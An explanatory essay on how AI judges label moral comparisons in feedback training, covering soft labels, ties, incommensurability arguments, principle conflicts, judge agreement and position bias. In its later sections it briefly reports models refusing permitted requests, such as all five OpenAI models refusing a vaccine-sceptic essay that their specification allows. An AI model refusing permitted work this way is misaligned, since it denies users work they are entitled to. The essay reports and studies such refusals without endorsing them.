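# Judge uncertainty, ties, abstention and soft labels in AI feedback on moral questions

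## AI judges, moral principles and the verdicts they leave open

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains one language model on the verdicts of another. A developer writes down some principles, such as "be honest" or "avoid harm", and asks a model which of two answers to a question satisfies them better. Many thousands of these verdicts then replace human ratings. The method is simplest when all the principles favor the same answer. On moral questions they often do not, because two principles conflict, none of them bears on the difference between the answers, or one has several reasonable readings. The model making the comparison still returns a number, and a number near one half is hard to interpret. It may reflect something about the moral question or only the wording of the request.

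### From a written principle to a trained model

In the best-known version of the method, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. An early version of the model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes two responses, A and B, to a user's prompt. Another language model, the AI judge, receives the prompt, both responses and a principle, laid out as a multiple-choice question, and has to continue the text with "(A)" or "(B)". The team produced 182,831 such comparisons, each with a principle drawn at random from the 16 they had written. Under one of them, the judge has to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

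A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so a judge's output includes a probability for each answer as well as a choice. Suppose the judge gives "(A)" a probability of 0.44 and "(B)" 0.36, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The team can store 0.55 as the target for later training, which is called a soft label, or round it up to 1, which makes it a hard label.

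Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, and suspected that this was because the judge was well calibrated. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them match the reference answer. But the team checked calibration on comparisons where researchers had already decided which response was better, so the check doesn't show how to interpret a label of 0.55 on a question with no agreed answer. In another set of runs, the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The team limited them to between 40 and 60 percent because the trained assistant behaved better that way. A label of 0.60 from those runs typically stood for a near-certain verdict, so readers need to know how a soft label was made before they treat it as a measure of the judge's doubt.

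The comparisons go into a reward model, a network that learns to give any single response a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and whose present use Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out. It makes the probability that A beats B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

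P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the gap d is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Equal scores give 0.50. A soft label of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of 0.2, and one of 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. No finite gap gives a probability of 1, so a hard label keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else in the training stops it.

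In the last stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model. Training no longer uses the probabilities at this point, and treats a response that leads by 0.2 simply as the one with the higher reward.

### The dying father

In an invented case, a woman writes that her father is dying and the police have just arrested her brother, and she asks whether to tell her father. Response A advises her to tell him, and Response B advises her to keep silent. The judge has two principles, one that favours the more honest response and one that favours the kinder response.

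Principles conflict when, for example, honesty favours response A and kindness favours response B. Buyl and colleagues found such conflicts in 15 to 20 percent of the response pairs in two public datasets. They use the term "indifference" for cases where no principle favours either response. Conflict and indifference both leave the verdict underdetermined, meaning that the stated principles, correctly applied, do not settle which response is better.

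The pipeline still produces a label, but what the label means depends on how the team gives the judge its principles. If the team draws one principle per comparison, the judge may give A 0.95 whenever it is given honesty and 0.05 whenever it is given kindness. Over many such cases the reward model averages the two and scores A and B about level, although no single verdict was close to 0.50. If the judge receives both principles at once, it has to weigh them itself, and a 0.50 then comes from that weighing rather than from averaging opposed verdicts. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such cases require a further judgement, perhaps from the annotators' instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way a team aggregates its labels. The finished labels then look as if they followed from the principles, and nobody can recover the deciding judgement from them.

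### What a probability of one half can mean

Suppose the judge has both principles before it and returns exactly 0.50. At least six different things could lie behind the figure.

The responses may be equally good. They may instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz defended this possibility in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) argues for a related one, that two options can be "on a par", which means they are comparable but by a relation other than better, worse or equal. Or "better" may be vague here, as "bald" is when applied to a man with thinning hair. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome, 1997) asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. Size, place in the landscape and technical achievement all count, but nothing fixes exactly how much each counts.

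Those accounts all attribute the even split to the responses, but it may instead come from the judge, which may divide its credence between moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, treats doubt between theories much as decision theorists treat doubt about facts. On that model, the judge gives half its credence to a theory on which silence wrongs the father and half to one on which only suffering counts. The probability that A is better is then 0.50, but that does not make the two pieces of advice equally advisable. Suppose the theories measure value on a common scale, and A is better by 1 unit on the honesty theory while B is better by 5 on the suffering theory. B then leads by 2 units in expectation, but a label that records only the probability omits this difference in stakes.

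The judge's output may also work as a forecast of what people would say, since language models learn from human writing. If half of the people who write about such dilemmas would tell the father, 0.50 is a good estimate of the share who would vote to tell him, even if every voter feels certain.

The figure may also be an accident of the prompt. A judge that favours whichever response comes first might give A 0.80 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. The average over both orders is 0.50, which carries no information about fathers or sons. Prompt noise is change caused by wording, order and other features that should not matter. Stable uncertainty is a near-even probability that persists when wording and order vary. Stability is evidence against noise, but it does not help distinguish between the other five explanations.

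### Why evenly matched options need not be equal

The case against equality rests on what Chang calls the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Raz's version. A person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. Suppose the legal career were made slightly better. If the two careers had been equal, the improved legal career would now be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the careers were not equal to begin with.

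The general form of the argument has three premises: A is neither better nor worse than B; A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A; and A+ is not better than B. It follows that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. All three premises must compare the options in the same respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. One thing can be better than another only in some respect, for example as a career or as a work of art. For an AI judge, the covering consideration is the principle in the prompt. The case of the dying father is easy if that principle is honesty alone, but hard if the judge must compare by honesty and kindness together.

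A+ is response A with an added sentence suggesting that the daughter begin by saying her brother is unhurt. A+ is better than A. But someone who found telling and silence evenly matched would be unlikely to switch to telling because of that sentence. If so, the two original responses were not equally good, since improving one of two equally good responses would make it better than the other.

A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this pattern. If a judge prefers A+ to A with probability 0.90 but returns 0.50 both for A against B and for A+ against B, no set of scores matches all three probabilities. A probability of 0.50 requires equal scores, so A and A+ would both have to score the same as B, and A+ could not outscore A. If the three scores are free to vary and the three comparisons carry equal weight, the closest fit under the usual loss function gives A+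 a 76 percent chance against A and a 64 percent chance against B, and gives B a 64 percent chance against A. The reward model then ranks A+ above B and B above A, although the judge returned 0.50 for both comparisons.

The formula is an example of what the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, using Chang's phrase, calls the "trichotomy assumption", which holds that one of any two options must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that acting on this distortion at scale becomes misalignment. She proposes building systems that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. The arithmetic confirms the distortion, but how much damage it does in a trained model is an empirical question that depends partly on how common such triples of responses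 are in the data.

Raz and Chang disagree about what follows when neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. If better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare, the options are incomparable. Chang argues that there is a fourth way. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a slight difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three ordinary relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth must. The premise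 about slight differences has drawn published objections. Comparability matters to Chang because she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, whereas Raz thinks either choice is justified as long as neither option is worse. A training team doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because on both views equal scores misdescribe the pair.

### Ignorance, or a vague word

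A sceptic can accept the intuition about the lawyer and the clarinettist and still reject the conclusion. Perhaps one career is slightly better and nobody can tell which, or perhaps the two are exactly equal and people fail to see that the improved legal career is better. Very different goods are hard to compare, so "I don't know" may be all that anyone is entitled to say. Chang calls this objection simple but powerful, and answers it with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. Suppose you taste both and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. No unknown fact could make these judgments wrong, because they are about how the drinks taste to you.

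The reply works for drinks but not for the dying father, because nobody has that kind of authority over what the daughter ought to do. Chang allows that a sceptic could concede the case of drinks and no other. She therefore adds a second case, in which an appointments committee compares the written work of two philosophers. The members read everything, take advice from around the world, argue at length and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. They regard this as a judgement the evidence supports, not as a report that they are unsure, and anyone who says that all such committees are mistaken needs to explain where they go wrong. This argument has some force for people who have deliberated with care, but it gives much less support to a language model that produced its 0.50 in a single step.

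Broome instead explains such cases by vagueness. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one whose income can vary. The secure career is better if its income is very high and worse if its income is very low, and in between there may be a zone with no clear answer. Raz holds that in this zone it is false that the secure career is better and false that the adventurous one is. Broome holds that both claims are neither true nor false. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.

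If the upper edge of the zone were blurred, there would be incomes at which it is false that the adventurous career is better, and neither true nor false that the secure one is. The collapsing principle implies that the secure career is better at all of those incomes, so the edge cannot be blurred. A zone of the kind Raz describes would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, and some tiny rise in salary would take the secure career from "not better" to "better". Broome finds this implausible and concludes that the whole zone is vague. He supports the principle by imagining that he has to name a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater than Exe, and not false that Exe is greater than Wye, he should name it after Exe without hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have published many counterexamples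 to the principle, and advises caution about any conclusion that depends on it.

Broome's principle also has a general form, on which A is better than B whenever "A is better" is in any way truer than "B is better". Anyone who accepts it cannot take a soft label of 0.55 to mean that "A is better" is slightly truer than "B is better", because even a slight lead would make A better outright. The 0.55 could still measure how confident the judge is.

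In principle, a team can use small improvements as a test by adding the helpful sentence to A, asking the judge again, and checking whether the probability moves. A clear move towards A+ would suggest that the original responses were equally good. A probability that stays at 0.50 would fit parity, incomparability or vagueness. It would also fit divided credence, because the theory that only suffering counts still ranks silence above a gentler way of telling, and it would fit human disagreement if the people on each side keep their views.

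### Hart, Dworkin and what a soft label describes

Legal philosophers have long argued over the same problem with human judges. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), held that general rules have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where their application is open. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car but may leave unsettled whether it covers roller skates. A court that has to decide uses discretion and makes a small piece of new law. Ronald Dworkin rejected this view in writings that began in the late 1960s. He argued that law contains principles as well as rules, and that the principles still bind the judge when the rules don't settle a case. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the estate, but the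 court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that a hard case has a right answer, the one that follows from the best interpretation of the law as a whole, even if able lawyers go on disagreeing and nobody can prove it.

Buyl and colleagues brought this debate into the study of AI feedback. They argue that whoever labels a comparison has a form of discretion like a court's whenever the principles conflict or favor neither response, and has to weigh principles against one another as Dworkin's judges do. They add that courts develop precedent slowly, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas a deployed model can repeat one discretionary choice across millions of conversations at once.

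What the 0.50 in the case of the dying father describes depends on whether Dworkin or Hart is right. On Dworkin's view, one response is better, and the soft label accurately records the judge's ignorance of which. A wiser judge with more time would move towards 0 or 1, so the team has reason to look for a better-informed verdict to replace the label. On Hart's view, the principles don't settle which response is better, so a wiser judge would still give 0.50, and anyone who turns that into a hard label is making new law. A probability represents this situation poorly. If neither response is better, each has zero probability of being better, but the two probabilities in a soft label must add up to 1, so the 0.50 only stands in for a missing verdict.

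Dworkin's view does not transfer easily to a list of principles for a chatbot. His judges interpret a dense body of statutes, precedents and institutional history. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and a few short instructions give an interpreter little to work with. Hart's description is more plausible on the narrow question of what such a list requires. Dworkin may still be right about the wider question of what the daughter ought to do, since the moral reasons that bear on her choice are not limited to those on the list. A comparison can therefore have a morally right answer that the principles do not settle.

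In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin added that claiming there is no right answer is different from being uncertain, since it is a positive claim that needs its own argument. Chang's appointments committee is an attempt at such an argument, because its members have evidence that neither candidate is better. An AI judge's score of 0.50 on its own shows only low confidence, so a team that wants to treat the daughter's question as open needs a separate argument.

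## Finding the comparisons that the principles do not settle

A team can look for such an argument in the principles before it looks at any probability. If honesty favours telling the father, kindness favours silence and nobody has ranked the two, the principles leave the daughter's question open even if the judge returns a probability of 0.99. The practical problem is finding cases like hers in a dataset of a hundred thousand comparisons, which no team will read by hand.

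### One principle at a time

For every comparison, Buyl and colleagues ask a language model (the "oracle"), for each principle separately, which response adheres to it better. The oracle can also answer that neither clearly does, or that the principle is irrelevant. They class the comparison as a consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, as a conflict if principles favour different responses, and as indifference if no principle favours either.

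The case of the dying father is a conflict because honesty and kindness favour different responses. If we added another principle, such as one against posing as a professional adviser, the judge would probably answer "neither" for it, and the case would still be a conflict. If B also advised telling the father, in slightly different words, the judge might answer "neither" for both honesty and kindness, and the pair would count as indifference. If B advised a cruel lie, both principles would favour A.

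The classes are coarse. A comparison counts as a conflict whether the principles split twenty to one or ten to ten, and it counts as a consensus if one principle favors a response and all the others are indifferent. Editing the list of principles may only move comparisons from one class to another. Buyl and colleagues point out that extra principles can reduce indifference but are likely to create more conflict, and that more specific principles can reduce conflict but may leave more comparisons without guidance.

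Their conflict rate of 15 to 20 percent comes from two human-labelled safety datasets, with 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the oracle. The 21 principles were the opening statements of Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for chatbots. Some of these statements contradict each other. For example, one puts the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The team asked each question with the responses in both orders and dropped the cases that showed a bias towards one position (0.7 percent on HH-RLHF and 3 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF).

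On both datasets, each of the 21 principles favoured neither response in more than half of the comparisons. In one HH-RLHF comparison where the principles conflicted, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is right. One response asks whether it would help to know what belief in God can do for the friend, and the other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. "Balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favoured the response about belief, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favoured the one about persuasion. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the response about belief, DeepSeek-V3 chose the one about persuasion, and GPT-4o chose neither.

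Buyl and colleagues also counted how often each principle was on the winning side of a conflict, and used the counts to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players. The people who labelled HH-RLHF sided most with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They sided least with free speech, obedience and helpfulness, and no principle always won. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put roughly 35 percent of the pairs of principles in the opposite order to the human ranking, and DeepSeek-V3 about 53 percent. A random ranking would reverse half. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore changes which principle wins, even if the list of principles stays the same.

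### When people contradict a consensus

Human labels contradicted the consensus in 28.9 percent of consensus pairs on HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though these should be the easy pairs. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. The term is harsh, because the annotators were not working from these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what is harmful. The 28.9 percent may include labels from careless annotators, labels from annotators who cared about something missing from the list, and pairs where the consensus itself is wrong because GPT-4o misapplied a principle.

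GPT-4o also took part as an annotator, giving one overall verdict per comparison. On HH-RLHF it contradicted the consensus in 0.65 percent of cases, compared with 9.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-4o's own readings of the principles define the consensus, so its low rate does not show that it follows the principles best. If it took "non-threatening" to mean polite, the mistake would affect both the consensus and its overall verdict, and the two would still agree.

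Any team that uses one model both to sort its comparisons and to label them has the same problem. Using a second model as the oracle would help, and so would a few hundred pairs to which people had applied the principles one at a time. Neither would fully solve it because, as Buyl and colleagues concede, many principles are too vague for any oracle to apply without using its own discretion.

### Writing conflicts on purpose

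Existing data contain only the conflicts that users happened to raise. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated new ones to test model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They started from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat model. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write a user request that puts each pair in conflict. They then added versions in which the user already favours one of the values. More than 410,000 requests remained after filtering. In one, the user asks for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

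Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it, and the team used the scale to score all twelve answers. The team calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six answers score 1 and six score 5, for example, the standard deviation is 2. The team counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two answers to be three or more points apart.

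Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues looked separately at five OpenAI models trained to follow the company's published Model Spec. Three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the whole Model Spec and marked every response "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". By majority vote, the judges found all five responses non-compliant on 9.7 percent of the requests with high disagreement, compared with 0.7 percent of those with low disagreement. The rules are a likely cause when five quite different responses all break them.

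In another sample of 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges passed all five responses to 17.9 percent of the requests. One user asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some offered safety advice and others offered nothing, and the judges passed them all. This is close to principle indifference, since the judges had no ground in the Model Spec for preferring the more useful refusals.

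Disagreement between models narrows the search for faulty rules but does not identify them. Even when disagreement was high, at least one response passed for about 90 percent of requests. Because the team wrote the requests to provoke conflict, a developer can't use these rates to estimate how common unsettled comparisons are in ordinary training data.

### What specifications offer when principles collide

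OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI first, then developers, then users. This ranking doesn't settle conflicts between two of OpenAI's own principles. For example, models should "assume best intentions", but they should also withhold information that could do harm. Zhang and colleagues found requests that might come from a legitimate researcher or from someone dangerous, where helping violates the safety rules and refusing violates the rule about intentions.

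The Model Spec calls for neutrality on contested questions, with headings such as "assume an objective point of view" and "don't have an agenda". This is hard to apply to a moral choice. In one scenario about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed social equity and another market logic. Zhang and colleagues regard both responses as reasonable but also as violations of neutrality, and they doubt that a truly neutral position always exists.

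Anthropic's earlier lists of principles have similar gaps. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note that an instruction to choose the response that is less risky for humanity in the long run can conflict with another about respecting everyone's privacy and independence. They add that such conflicts need a structured way to decide which principle takes priority, like the rule that federal law overrides state law in the United States, and that the lists do not provide one.

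### How far three judges agree

The judges of the Model Spec often disagreed about the same response. Over 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with o3 67.5 percent of the time and with Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4 percent of the time, while o3 and Gemini agreed 76.8 percent of the time. Judges who guessed would also agree fairly often, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

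Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues counted both "ambiguous" and "non-compliant" as flags. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of responses, o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 36.5 percent, an average of 40 percent. Two judges who each flagged 40 percent at random would both flag a response 16 percent of the time and both pass it 36 percent of the time, so p_e is 0.52. The average observed agreement is 0.72. Kappa is therefore 0.20 divided by 0.48, or about 0.42, which means the judges' agreement was 42 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

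Correcting for chance agreement matters most when flags are rare. Two judges who each flagged 5 percent of responses at random would agree about 90 percent of the time, but their kappa would be zero.

Kappa measures how much judges disagree but not why. Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases, found few outright errors, and attributed most of the disputes to different interpretations of the Model Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. In another case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal as the kind of pushback a conscientious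 employee might give, but Claude 4 Sonnet did not, on the grounds that users may have their own material transformed.

Merging "ambiguous" with "non-compliant" discards useful information. A judge that answers "ambiguous" may have found the kind of case a training team is looking for, but the merged figures count the case as a failure by the model.

### A list is not yet a decision rule

Judges who interpret every principle the same way would still need a way to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this step matters. Their method reverses Constitutional AI. A language model looks at pairs of responses that people have already judged and proposes principles that would explain their choices. A model then applies each principle to each pair and answers A, B or "not applicable". An "executor" produces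 the verdict. It can be an AI judge that receives the whole list of principles and picks a response, or a fixed rule such as a majority vote over the principles. Another fixed rule, priority voting, follows only the applicable principle that has best matched human choices.

Given the same principles, the AI judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4 percent of comparisons, averaged over three datasets and six sets of models. Random choices would agree on 50 percent. The AI judge and priority voting agreed on 71.0 percent. The datasets record general preferences between chatbot answers, and only PRISM has much social and ethical content, so agreement on moral questions could be higher or lower.

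Suppose the list for the dying father also includes respecting the brother's privacy, which favours silence. Silence then wins a majority vote by two to one, but telling wins under priority voting with honesty ranked first. An AI judge could go either way, and either verdict would be consistent with the list, because it gives the considerations without their weights. The result of a majority vote also depends on how the drafter divides up the principles. If someone splits kindness into "be gentle" and "avoid causing distress", silence gains a vote even though nobody's values have changed.

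Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles and had a model rewrite doubtful ones, using cases where those principles had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the AI judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4 percent. The majority vote's accuracy in predicting human choices rose from 60.7 to 64.6 percent, while the AI judge's rose from 64.5 to 65.5 percent. Vague or narrow principles had apparently left gaps that the AI judge filled with its own preferences. Better drafting closed some of these gaps, but the AI judge and the majority vote still disagreed on more than a fifth of the verdicts.

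The team also changed the model that applies the principles. When two models both found a principle applicable, they favoured the same response about 72 percent of the time. But a single model agreed with itself across repeated runs only 80.5 percent of the time. Variation between runs could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, so a team that compares two judges should first run each one twice.

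### Rewriting the rules, or prescribing how to read them

A principle can also leave a comparison open because its words have several reasonable readings. Telling the father might be the kind choice, if he would want the chance to speak to his son. To see how common such ambiguity is, He and colleagues turned Anthropic's published principles into 56 rules and asked five openly available models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, though not always the same model. For a rule about recognising a right to universal equality, the models disagreed in more than 85 percent.

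They tested two remedies that they took from law, where legislatures redraft vague statutes and courts follow conventions for reading them. For the redrafting, a judge model applied each rule under 12 different instructions. One told it to read the rule narrowly, another to read it broadly, and the rest came from more specific legal conventions. A second model proposed new wordings, and the team selected those that brought the 12 verdicts closer together. They measured disagreement by entropy:

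H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of readings that give each verdict. H is 0 when all 12 readings agree, 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split six to six. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut the average over 5,000 conversations from 0.413 to 0.033. The other four rules that the team rewrote also improved sharply.

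Seven people checked the new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the selected versions, but one change looks substantial. The original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, and the new one forbids it to "promote or condone" them. A response that gives a soup recipe does not oppose torture, so readers can argue about whether it satisfies the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the new one. Some of the gain may come from replacing a requirement with a prohibition that ordinary conversations never violate. In a dataset of comparisons, two responses that both avoid condoning torture would then tie under the new rule, even if judges had disagreed about what the original rule meant.

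The other remedy is to keep a rule's wording and tell every judge how to interpret it. Across five models and five heavily disputed rules, judges disagreed the most, or close to the most, when they had no such instruction. Many different instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

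Judges can agree on how to apply a rule without understanding it as its author meant it, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Their agreement also doesn't remove conflicts between rules. If a team defines kindness as sparing people immediate distress, its judges will agree that the kind choice is silence, but the honest choice will still be to tell. To remove that conflict, the team would have to add a rule such as "at a deathbed, kindness comes before honesty", and so would answer the daughter's question itself. That may be reasonable, and the decision would at least be in the text, where others can object to it, rather than hidden in a label, as in the cases Razeghi describes.

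### What each test catches and misses

Asking about one principle at a time reveals conflict and indifference, but it relies on a single reading of each principle. If the oracle's reading of kindness favours candour, its answers will show a consensus for telling the father and hide the ambiguity. A panel of judges, or one judge given several prescribed readings, can expose the ambiguity if the readings really differ.

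However, models with similar training may interpret the principles the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Yet under the Model Spec, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. A search for disagreement between models would have missed the vaccine request. It was found only because the judges also checked the responses against the Model Spec.

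Switching between executors reveals when a rule for combining principles is missing, but it can't reveal a consideration that the list leaves out. For example, if honesty is the only principle on the list, every executor picks the option of telling, and the comparison looks settled.

Razeghi describes another limit of tests on stored pairs. A trained model writes its own responses, so a test that offers only telling or silence cannot show how often the model would instead ask the daughter what her father would want to know. The model's responses also change during training, so a team that sorts its comparisons only once at the start will not know how many of the later ones its principles do not settle.

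## Getting a probability from an AI judge

A training team can sort comparisons by principle to learn where to expect open verdicts, but it still needs a probability for each comparison. It can get one from an AI judge in several ways, and the results can differ widely. For the same comparison, a judge may give 0.55 by one method and 0.99 by another.

### Reading the answer tokens

In the original method of Bai and colleagues, the judge was a pretrained language model, meaning one that had learned to continue text but had no further training as an assistant. Its prompt opened with a few worked examples of the labelling task. Then came the conversation, one principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The team took the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words, which are the natural logarithms of their probabilities, and normalised them:

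P(A) = e^(ℓA) / (e^(ℓA) + e^(ℓB))

where ℓA and ℓB are the two log-probabilities. Suppose the principle for the case of the dying father is kindness, and response A again advises the daughter to tell him. The judge gives "(A)" a probability of 0.54 and "(B)" 0.36, so the log-probabilities are −0.62 and −1.02. The formula gives 0.54 divided by 0.90, or 0.60 for telling.

Normalising discards the remaining 0.10, which the model had spread over other words. That does little harm here. But probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 would also give 0.60, even though 90 percent of the probability would be on something other than the two answers, such as the start of a refusal. A team can catch these cases by storing the sum of the two probabilities along with the label.

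Bai and colleagues found that drawing one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison made the reward model's scores more robust than using the same principle throughout. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure, with four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power.

Because one principle is drawn for each comparison, each probability reflects doubt about applying that principle alone. The 0.60 means the judge is unsure which advice is kinder. It contains no information about honesty or the conflict between the two principles. To measure that conflict, the team can label the comparison once under each principle and keep the two probabilities separate.

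### Asking in both orders

Bai and colleagues describe asking the judge once per comparison. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google asked twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the two probabilities. Suppose telling the father is now option (B) and the judge gives each option 0.45. Dividing by their total gives telling 0.50. It gets 0.60 in the other order, so its final label is 0.55.

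Lee and colleagues showed judges each pair of responses in both orders and measured how often a judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different response. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest of three PaLM 2 models did so in 18 percent of cases, the middle one in 21 percent and the smallest in 56 percent. In those cases the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction for position and has to test its own judge.

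Averaging the readings from both orders cancels a constant lean towards one position, but it hides how far apart they were. Readings of 0.95 and 0.15 average 0.55, as do readings of 0.60 and 0.50. Large contradictions may be common. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared the relevance of search results. In about 75 percent of the pairs that ended as ties, the judge gave opposite verdicts in the two orders, each with more than 0.95 confidence. With that pattern, averages near one half would come mostly from opposite verdicts that were each nearly certain. Judging relevance differs from judging morality, but a team that already asks in both orders can check for these contradictions by keeping both numbers.

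*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) converts the averaged probability into entropy, the measure of disagreement introduced earlier for readings of a rule. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.99 and one of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29. On several benchmarks, this score was better calibrated than standard measures of confidence and better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. However, it has the same weakness as the average. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 give the same entropy as probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15, because both pairs average 0.55.

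The result can also depend on whether the team averages before or after converting probabilities into verdicts. Suppose telling gets 0.90 in one order and 0.40 in the other. If the team converts each probability into a verdict first, the responses get one vote each and tie. If it averages the probabilities first, telling gets 0.65 and wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both procedures with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer. Averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7 to 73.1 percent. Even when the two orders produce opposite verdicts, their relative strength carries information about which response is better.

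### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues report a large advantage for soft labels over hard ones in their runs without written reasoning. For the runs with reasoning, they used a model already trained as a helpful assistant, because it wrote better arguments. The model usually said outright which option was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 100 percent. The team tried clamping them, which means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Limits of 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, and limits of 40 and 60 percent helped more.

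The paper gives no figures for any of these comparisons. It presents them as choices that seemed, qualitatively, to make the trained assistant's responses better and more varied. The order of the results is useful, but readers can't tell how large the differences were.

Clamping limits the target reward gap that a label can set. It was used to moderate the trained model, which learned to give more extreme responses without it. It does not correct the judge's calibration. Calibration would replace 0.99 with the share of such verdicts that turn out to be right, and would normally keep stronger verdicts above weaker ones, whereas clamping at 60 percent gives 0.62 and 0.99 the same label.

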